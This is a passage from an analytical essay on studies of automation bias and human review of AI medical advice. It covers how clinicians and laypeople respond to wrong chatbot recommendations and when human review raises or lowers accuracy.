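ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than in a test of its accuracy, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and the result doesn't depend on how often the model makes them. A newer model gives wrong advice less often, but when it does, the doctor faces much the same problem. The problem may even be harder, since a better model has a better reputation and its mistakes may be subtler than planted ones.

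A bigger limitation is that half the vignettes had flawed advice, far more than a doctor should expect from a good system. If an advisor were wrong in one case out of 20 and each error caused a 28-point loss, the average loss would be only 1.4 points, and the help from the other 19 answers could easily outweigh it.

Doctors may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when it has usually been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. The physicians in the trial, by contrast, had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, no other patients and recent training in how models fail. The same researchers have since run a second trial, with 72 physicians, to test whether nudges make doctors less likely to accept wrong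 advice.

### Colleagues give wrong advice too

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors, and that uniform skepticism towards AI is the wrong goal. José Daniel Sánchez describes an experiment that provides some direct evidence for the first point. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

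This makes automation bias look more like ordinary deference to advice than a special weakness for machines. The problem is no smaller, though, because an AI advisor that is wrong about blood thinners can mislead doctors in thousands of hospitals on the same day, while a colleague with the same mistaken belief misleads only the few doctors who ask.

The second point depends on what skepticism costs. A clinician who receives advice can end up in one of four situations:

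| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician accepts it** | The advice helps | Over-reliance |
| **Clinician rejects it** | Under-reliance | The clinician catches the error |

Suppose an advisor is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor alone is right in 75. A doctor who always follows the advice gets 90 right. A doctor who overrules a random third of the advice gets about 85, if the doctor's errors are independent of the advisor's. To do better than 90, the doctor has to overrule mostly wrong answers. Correcting four of the ten wrong answers and overruling one of the right ones would give 93.

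Zwaan and colleagues are right as long as the advisor is clearly better than the doctor. In the group with planted errors, ChatGPT's advice was wrong half the time, so those physicians would probably have done well to doubt all of it. But they had no way to know the error rate from six cases. A doctor using a new product is in a similar position unless someone has measured and published its error rate.

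### When clinicians ignore good advice

Rejecting correct advice is also common. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students overrode a correct alert about a dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios. In practice, clinicians often override alerts, partly because many are irrelevant.

The best-known example with a chatbot, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done far better if they had found a way to copy its best answers.

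Nobody measured whether the physicians read good advice and dismissed it. Some may have, but others may have written poor prompts and never seen the good answers, a problem that needs a different remedy. In the Pakistani trial, the doctors received ready-made recommendations, so prompting skill mattered less. This may partly explain why the physicians gained so little from a good model while the doctors in the Pakistani trial lost so much to a bad one.

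Clinicians can be prone to automation bias and still do better with AI. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Some radiologists presumably missed cancers that the AI had not marked, but the extra cancers it helped them find outnumbered these.

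*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong support pushed accuracy below what people achieved alone. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability of 50% can't rise tenfold. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 50% chance of an accurate decision to about 91%.

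Telling right advice from wrong takes skill, and skill may fade with disuse. After four Polish centres introduced AI into routine colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction. Other things may have changed over that period, so AI may not have caused the drop. If it did, doctors who use an AI advisor may slowly lose the skill their hospital relies on to catch its mistakes.

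### Errors that nobody planted

Errors that researchers plant in software's advice are usually ones the doctor would not have made, whereas a model's real errors often occur in cases that also mislead doctors.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested whether doctors agree with wrong AI suggestions more often when they can see them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not.

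Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway. A study that only counted how often doctors agreed with a wrong AI would have attributed all 55.8% to automation bias, when at most 17 percentage points came from the AI. Even those 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The gain is probably smaller in ordinary practice, where doctors can look things up, which the study did not allow. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

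Clinicians are a weaker safety check on mistakes they would have made themselves. In those cases the AI does no extra harm, but the clinician has no reason to object to its advice.

A large trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copied an AI's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a chatbot called PreA with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, patients in two of the three groups spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, which then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read the report for about 15 seconds on average. Consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes without it.

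To check whether the specialists had copied from the chatbot, the team trained a classifier to tell their notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. It did no better than chance. The two sets of notes also had similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The notes do not establish whether the specialists copied PreA. The team let them read its report only on the patient's phone, to prevent them from copying text into the notes. The notes would also look alike whether doctors copied PreA or not, provided that PreA usually suggested what they would have concluded anyway. PreA's diagnoses matched the specialists' in about two thirds of the cases the team reviewed, and in most of the rest the specialist had written down no diagnosis. When there were two diagnoses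 to compare, they agreed more than nine times out of ten.

The specialists' answers also suggest that PreA influenced them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. Specialists who valued the diagnoses that much probably acted on some of them. To find out whether they also accepted PreA's mistakes, someone would have to check what they did in the visits where its diagnosis was wrong.

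## Whether people without medical training can spot a confident error

The user is often the only person who could catch a mistake in a consumer chatbot's answer. In experiments, people without medical training caught few mistakes.

To catch an error, a reader needs some prior view of the question, a cue that something in the answer is wrong, and a way to check. Suppose the advisor tells a woman with a blood clot and an earlier stomach bleed that trials support a lower dose for people like her, when the trials excluded anyone who had had such a bleed. She probably has no view of what the trials should show, and nothing in the claim looks odd. Even if she became suspicious, she would have to find the exclusion criteria in the trial report and realise that they apply to her.

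She would do much better with a mistake about herself, such as an answer that assumed she had never had a serious bleed.

### Why polish is a poor cue

A cue that an answer is right is useful only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Clear writing used to be a fairly good cue, because someone who could write clearly about blood thinners had usually studied them. But language models write just as clearly when they are wrong. Length is no better as a cue, since participants in Steyvers's study trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling which were right.

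A chatbot's friendly tone may do harm. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment with 477 adults in which a chatty, humanlike style made people accept a chatbot's false health advice with more confidence.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a study from MIT, tested whether readers notice bad medical answers. The team took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, which the team then sorted into high and low accuracy. The study had 300 participants in three experiments. In the most relevant one, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing their source.

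| Who wrote the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |

In an MIT study, readers trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it adds "even when it's wrong".

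Readers rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. At those rates, if they judged 1,000 answers from an advisor that is accurate 90% of the time, they would reject 13 of the 100 inaccurate answers and 45 of the 900 accurate ones. They would accept the other 87 inaccurate answers, and more than three quarters of their rejections would be mistakes.

The study's accuracy labels have a problem, though. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The physicians also knew they were grading an AI. When six other physicians graded the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors, although the doctors' answers were hasty forum posts, some with typos, and so an easy standard to match.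 Readers may have been right to accept some of the "low-accuracy" answers.

Another experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues had experts and non-experts judge 94 ChatGPT answers to questions with incomplete information, and the two groups agreed only 34% of the time. However, this figure doesn't show which group was too lenient.

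### Explanations that support the wrong answer

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from a study of skin images published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 623 people with no medical background each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI, which was right about exactly 10 of the 12.

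Everyone saw the AI's prediction. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation by a language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their own judgement alone:

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
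| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every addition that made right predictions more convincing also made wrong ones more convincing, and the written explanation did the most of both.

This makes sense because one AI model classified the image and a separate language model then wrote reasons for whatever the first had predicted. In one case, the first model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. A careful user who looked back at the photograph could well have seen the asymmetry and felt more certain of the wrong answer. An AI evidence advisor can similarly make a user more confident in a recommendation by correctly reporting a real trial that doesn't justify it.

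People also failed to discount bad explanations. Written explanations had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Perhaps a vague explanation gives the reader less to disagree with.

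### How accurate the AI has to be

These figures allow a break-even calculation. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the average change in accuracy with written explanations is

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 21.1/(13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. Above that, people do better with the AI and its explanation than on their own, assuming they would respond the same way to an AI with a different error rate.

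A developer who already shows predictions still has to decide whether to add the explanation. The explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong, so it improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the study was right 83% of the time, so a company that looked only at average accuracy would add the explanation.

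But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though a missed melanoma can be fatal and a false alarm typically leads to a doctor's visit and perhaps a biopsy. Half the photographs showed melanomas and half showed harmless moles. Across all four kinds of help, accuracy rose by about 6 points overall and about 11 points on the harmless moles, which implies a rise of only about 1 point on the melanomas. So the AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms and barely helped them find cancer.

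If a mistake that the AI causes is w times as bad as one that it prevents, the break-even point becomes

p = 21.1w/(13.4 + 21.1w)

If causing a mistake is w times as bad as correcting one is good, an advisor must be right 89% of the time to break even when w = 5, and 94% of the time when w = 10. Even an advisor that is right 95% of the time does net harm once w is above 12. For every 1,000 cases, it would correct about 127 mistakes and cause about 11, and most people would call that a success unless they looked at the mistakes it caused.

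Xu and colleagues found that their AI struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image, so someone with an unusual mole bears more of the risk while everyone else gets most of the benefit. The woman with the clot is closer to the person with the unusual mole because of her old stomach bleed.

Xu and colleagues also report that the most deferential participants had done worse than the rest without AI, getting 65.8% right compared with 72.5%. This may mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, but part of the link comes from how deference was defined. Participants counted as deferential if they misjudged both images that the AI got wrong, and someone who is bad at judging moles can do that without listening to the AI.

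### Whether doctors really did better

The same study included 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls expertise a "firewall", but that is hard to reconcile with the radiologists and AI-trained physicians who did much worse when given wrong advice.

The physicians had the different and much harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph, and without AI they got only 11.5% right. Their score was already so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the definition of deference has the same weakness here, since students who know fewer skin diseases will more often be wrong when the AI is wrong.

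The AI raised the physicians' accuracy by about 21 points. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, while the opposite was true of the public.

### Forming a view first

Half of the experiment tested the effect of timing. Some participants judged each image before they saw the AI's answer, while others saw the answer first and later reconsidered with it hidden. Among the public, the share who always erred when the AI did was 8.4 percentage points higher when the answer came first. Among physicians who read written explanations, it was 19 points higher.

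The preprint supports this order effect less strongly than Columbia DBMI does in presenting it as a firm result. The difference among the public could be due to chance, and once everyone had made both judgements, accuracy was about the same for the two orders in both groups. The effect is still plausible, because someone who has already committed to an answer will notice when the AI disagrees.

With almost no effort, the woman with the clot could also write down which way she leans, and why, before she opens the chatbot. If she wrote "I'm scared of another bleed" and the answer never mentioned bleeding, she would have a cue that something was missing. But her first view may be less reliable than the participants' judgments were. They got about 70% of the photographs right on their own, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most people would struggle to do better than guessing about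 what a set of drug trials found.

### When people have to describe the problem themselves

Participants in the skin study received the AI's answer ready-made, whereas a chatbot user has to get an answer from the system and then decide what to do with it.

Lutton (2026) reports on a randomized trial in JAMA Dermatology in which people with an AI tool named the skin condition in a photograph correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people who used standard methods. But the people with the AI tool understood the next steps no better, which suggests that identifying a condition and understanding what to do about it are separate skills.

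In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied chatbot use from the user's first message to the final decision. They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

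The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of cases when they conversed with participants. Participants named one in under 34.5% of their final answers, whichever model they used.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' odds. If a third of chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

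So about 26 points disappeared between the full scenario and the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer.

The first loss came partly from users and partly from the models. Of the 30 conversations the team read, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and in seven of those the user supplied more later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also responded inconsistently. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

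The second loss is the trial's best evidence on whether people can spot errors. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the list four doctors had drawn up. Participants listed 1.3 conditions each, of which 38.7% were on it. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants seem to have been almost unable to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, although a few may have noticed a relevant condition and left it out because it didn't affect their decision.

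Communication was the main problem when users tried to name conditions, but the models' own errors were a large part of the problem when users chose a level of care. Chatbot users chose the right level in at most 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The models themselves got only 56.3% right when given the full scenario, so a user who described everything perfectly and copied the answer would still have been wrong more than four times in ten.

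Some users steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have deliberately withheld a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. This check works without medical training, but it could be dangerous if the withheld symptom is the one that matters. Two other users trusted the chatbot because of humanlike qualities, such as seeming "pretty confident".

### Whether newer models would change the result

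Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are badly out of date. Current models would almost certainly choose the right level of care more often. Their questions to users may also be better, and a product that reads medical records can fill in some of what the user forgets. These improvements should shrink the first loss. The second loss is harder to predict, because a model that lists fewer wrong conditions leaves less for the user to sort out, but people may also examine its answers less closely.

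A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would settle much of this, but none seems to have appeared. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models without human users. Bean's team also ran a test without human users, in which a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores on particular scenarios did not predict how real people would do. A model's good score in a test without human users is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with its help.

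A much larger recent study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), did involve real users but had a different purpose. The experiment was offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used a basic one. Clinicians also rated their conversations as more comprehensive. Preparing for an appointment is a sensible use of a chatbot because it leads to a doctor, but feeling prepared doesn't show that someone can notice a mistake.

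### Whether readers open the sources

Most people don't open the links that would let them check an answer for themselves. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans and found that they clicked a source cited in Google's AI Overviews in about 1% of visits. Many of those searches were presumably for trivial facts, such as the time of a football match, that users had no reason to check.

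People click few references even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students evaluate answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with students hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Students still reported high satisfaction with most systems. The study was tiny, and its questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, gave students little reason to worry.

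People probably check sources more often when the stakes are higher. In Villavicencio's experiment with hard medical questions, people who saw no confidence scores clicked links on 56% of questions. Someone deciding whether to stay on a blood thinner for life may well check more often than someone asking out of curiosity.

Links affect readers even when they don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, and made some of the citations random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations had nothing to do with the answer. Readers who treat links as a sign of quality are relying on something any system can easily add.

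People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have made them more critical, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports nearly the reverse from a large experiment with AI search results. People who trusted the AI more clicked more on its results but spent less time with the content. Click rates alone are a poor measure of how well people check, because people may click out of either scrutiny or trust.

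The evidence that checking helps is thin. According to Век, only real fact-checking protected people from a chatbot's false advice, and only half of the people did it. Those who checked may already have been more careful or better informed. A better experiment would plant errors in medical answers, require a random half of the readers to open the sources, and count how many errors each group caught.

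Opening a source can make matters worse. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all of which have links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A parent who followed such a link would find a professional-looking clinic making the same claims as the chatbot. Doctors can be misled too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians, who did not know that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong.

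The advisor chooses the links in its answer, so a mistaken advisor will tend to offer sources that share its mistake. The woman with the clot would probably learn more from a source she found herself, such as the plain-language summary of a Cochrane review, where she could read how certain the evidence is for people who have had a clot. She would still need someone else to tell her how much the stomach bleed changes things.

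## Review by people: when it helps and how to design it

The woman with the clot will probably take the question to her doctor, who may correct a mistake in the AI evidence advisor's answer but may also talk her out of good advice.

### When review raises accuracy

Suppose an advisor is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share d of its wrong advice and spoils a share f of its right advice. The final advice is right if the advisor was right and the reviewer left the answer alone, or if the advisor was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

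accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes. If the reviewer also spoils 5% of the right advice, accuracy falls to 89.5%, because the reviewer fixes 4 answers in every 100 and ruins 4.5. If the reviewer spoils only 2% of the right advice, accuracy rises to 92.2%.

Review helps whenever (1 − a)d is greater than af. This gets harder as advisors improve, because a better advisor leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. The table shows how much right advice a reviewer who corrects 40% of mistakes can spoil before review lowers accuracy:

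| Advisor's accuracy | Right advice the reviewer can spoil |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Real reviewers may change more right suggestions to wrong ones than this. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the suggested ratings were right for 28 of 40 images, or 70%. The very experienced radiologists corrected about 46% of the wrong suggestions but replaced about 18% of the right ones with wrong ratings, so their accuracy works out at 71%, hardly better than the suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy works out at 62%, so they would have done better to copy every suggestion.

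The formula counts all mistakes equally, which can make review look worse than it is. If the 4 corrected answers would have led to serious bleeds and the 4.5 spoiled ones led only to extra appointments, the review was worth having. The formula also sets a demanding standard for d, because a doctor who suspects that the advice about a blood thinner is wrong still has to find the right advice, perhaps by phoning a specialist.

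### The argument that doctors make AI advice worse

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use or supervise it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their main evidence on human review, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made results worse where the AI outperformed people.

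The essay gives two reasons why doctors may be poor reviewers. Experts tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that an algorithm is more accurate, which raises f. Doctors may also lose skill as they rely on AI, which lowers d. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, so the first reason need not contradict the experiments on automation bias, in which clinicians accepted too much.

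Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it first appears. It cites a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone, but that doesn't show the doctors made the results worse. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also relies on the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it. Poor prompts may explain part of that gap, so it can't all be attributed to physicians making the AI's advice worse.

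A later trial tested treatment decisions, which are closer to what an evidence advisor does. According to Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians with a language model did better than physicians with conventional resources, but no better than the model alone. So doctors may well do better with AI than without it, even if they add nothing to the AI's accuracy. Emanuel and his co-authors compare doctors using AI with AI alone, while hospitals deciding whether to buy a tool usually care about how doctors using it compare with doctors who don't.

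Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That choice is defensible, because if an old model already beat doctors, a newer one probably does too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about current ones.

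### What MAI-DxO adds to the argument

Striking recent evidence on AI working alone comes from a study of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), published in Science on 22 October 2026. The system has a language model act as a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask and which tests to order, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

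In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, each case begins with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The AI system then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time, and a gatekeeper program answers from the full case. If the case doesn't include a test's result, the program generates a realistic one. Once the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge scores it from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

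MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports both sets of results.

The physicians were generalists working alone on notoriously difficult cases, and in practice they would have called a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still 33 points. The study did not have doctors review MAI-DxO's answers, so it gives a value for a but not for d or f.

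It does suggest that generalists would be poor reviewers of diagnoses this hard. If doctors who get 36% right replaced MAI-DxO's diagnosis with their own in a random tenth of cases, accuracy would fall from 83% to about 78%. To avoid lowering accuracy, they would have to be much better than chance at picking which diagnoses to replace. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, so it won't measure review either.

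Studies of AI alone have also moved beyond invented cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a test on the records of real emergency patients, in which an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same information. In a 2023 randomized trial that the JAMA essay cites, diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The AI group may have been faster partly because the AI was available every day, while a doctor may see a patient only every few weeks.

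### What a reviewer can add

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, defended the doctor's role by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but their reluctance isn't evidence about accuracy.

A better reply is that without a doctor, the AI usually still depends on a patient to describe the problem and act on the answer. In Bean's trial, people using a chatbot named a relevant condition far less often than the same models did when researchers gave the models the full scenario. Most of the studies in the JAMA essay gave the AI a complete case or simulated the patient. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares studies of this kind to licensing exams, because they isolate reasoning from the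 rest of a doctor's work.

Someone also has to examine the patient. In an experiment about a patient with chest pain, Goh, Bunning and colleagues could not show GPT-4 the heart tracing, so they described it in words, including a subtle abnormality that many of the physicians might have missed on the tracing. They doubt that this affected the result, but it shows how much human work can go into a case before an AI reads it. Current models can read images, but they still can't physically examine a patient.

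An AI advisor may also lack facts that nobody has entered. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks that required them to take a history, make a diagnosis and carry out the necessary clinical steps. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but met all the criteria in only 29.4%. It asked most of the essential questions and completed the required actions in fewer than half the tasks. All-or-nothing scoring is harsh, and many doctors would presumably fail it too. In simulated consultations, physicians judged Google's medical AI, AMIE, better than doctors at taking a history, so people may not keep their advantage in asking questions for long.

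The woman's doctor may still know something that no question would bring out. For example, her stomach bleed eight years ago may have come from an ulcer caused by painkillers she stopped taking long ago. If her records just list "stomach bleed", an advisor could read every trial correctly and still overestimate her risk.

The doctor can also help her work out how much she fears a bleed compared with a clot. An AI advisor could ask her about this too, but a doctor who has known her for years may notice that she is understating her fear. And if the treatment goes badly, she has a named person who took responsibility for it and will see her again.

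In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution about AI alone because of medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. People in that field measure whether clinicians took the right steps separately from whether patients got better, because taking the right steps doesn't guarantee that patients improve. MAI-DxO's 83% concerns only whether the right steps were taken.

These contributions suggest a narrower job for the reviewer. Doctors could look for wrong or missing facts about the patient, and overrule the advice only if they find one, rather than redo the advisor's reading of the trials, which it may do better than they can. Suppose an advisor is 90% accurate, and such a reviewer corrects 30% of its mistakes but spoils 1% of its right advice. Accuracy rises to 92.1%, while the reviewer who corrected 40% and spoiled 5% lowered it to 89.5%.

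### Reviewing only the doubtful answers

Reviewers can also do less damage if they see fewer right answers. Suppose the advisor gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a warning system flags 20 of them, 12 right and 8 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong answers they see and spoils 5% of the right ones, reviewing everything would lower the number of right answers to 89.5. Reviewing only the flagged answers would raise it to 92.6 and take a fifth of the time.

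This depends on a good warning system. The one in the example catches eight of the ten mistakes and has an AUC of about 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature. No one will review the other two mistakes, and a hospital might find those hard to defend.

The team behind the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians has since tested a warning of this sort. Their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 72 physicians, again with AI training, to two groups. Both diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of these. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues:

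- **A benchmark cue** gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set the physicians' general expectations.
- **A case cue** gave an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a red, amber or green style of traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging because training alone had not protected physicians in the first trial, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

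Nobody got only one of the cues, so we can't tell from the trial which of them worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have worked, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and so could not help a physician tell sound recommendations from flawed ones. If the figure was high, it would also have been misleading, since half the recommendations contained errors.

It is also unclear how the physicians used the light. Some may have read a doubtful recommendation more carefully, while others may have rejected anything with a bad rating. The second group would be deferring to three models instead of one, which does not fit well with the team's hope that the cues will "preserve clinical judgment". A company could get the benefit of those rejections without a doctor by withholding answers the other models rate poorly.

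The overall score combines cases with and without planted errors. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. If the cues also made physicians doubt sound advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger, and that doubt would do more harm in ordinary use, where most advice is sound.

Rarer errors would also make the warnings less reliable. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half the answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a wrong answer. When one answer in 20 is wrong, only 30% do, and doctors may start to ignore the warnings, as they do with drug alerts. The light would also miss errors that all the models share, and models are less likely to share errors that researchers plant.

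### Deciding first and giving reasons

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. The simplest version asks them to commit to a view first, which may have helped a little in the skin-image experiment.

The chest-pain experiment by Goh, Bunning and colleagues gives some evidence that people who have committed to a view will change it on good advice rather than defend it. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing the patient and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they either read a response from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

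So the physicians were willing to change their minds. But the experiment can't show whether the order helped, because none of them saw the AI's advice first. It also had no group that reconsidered without AI, and some people improve just by thinking again.

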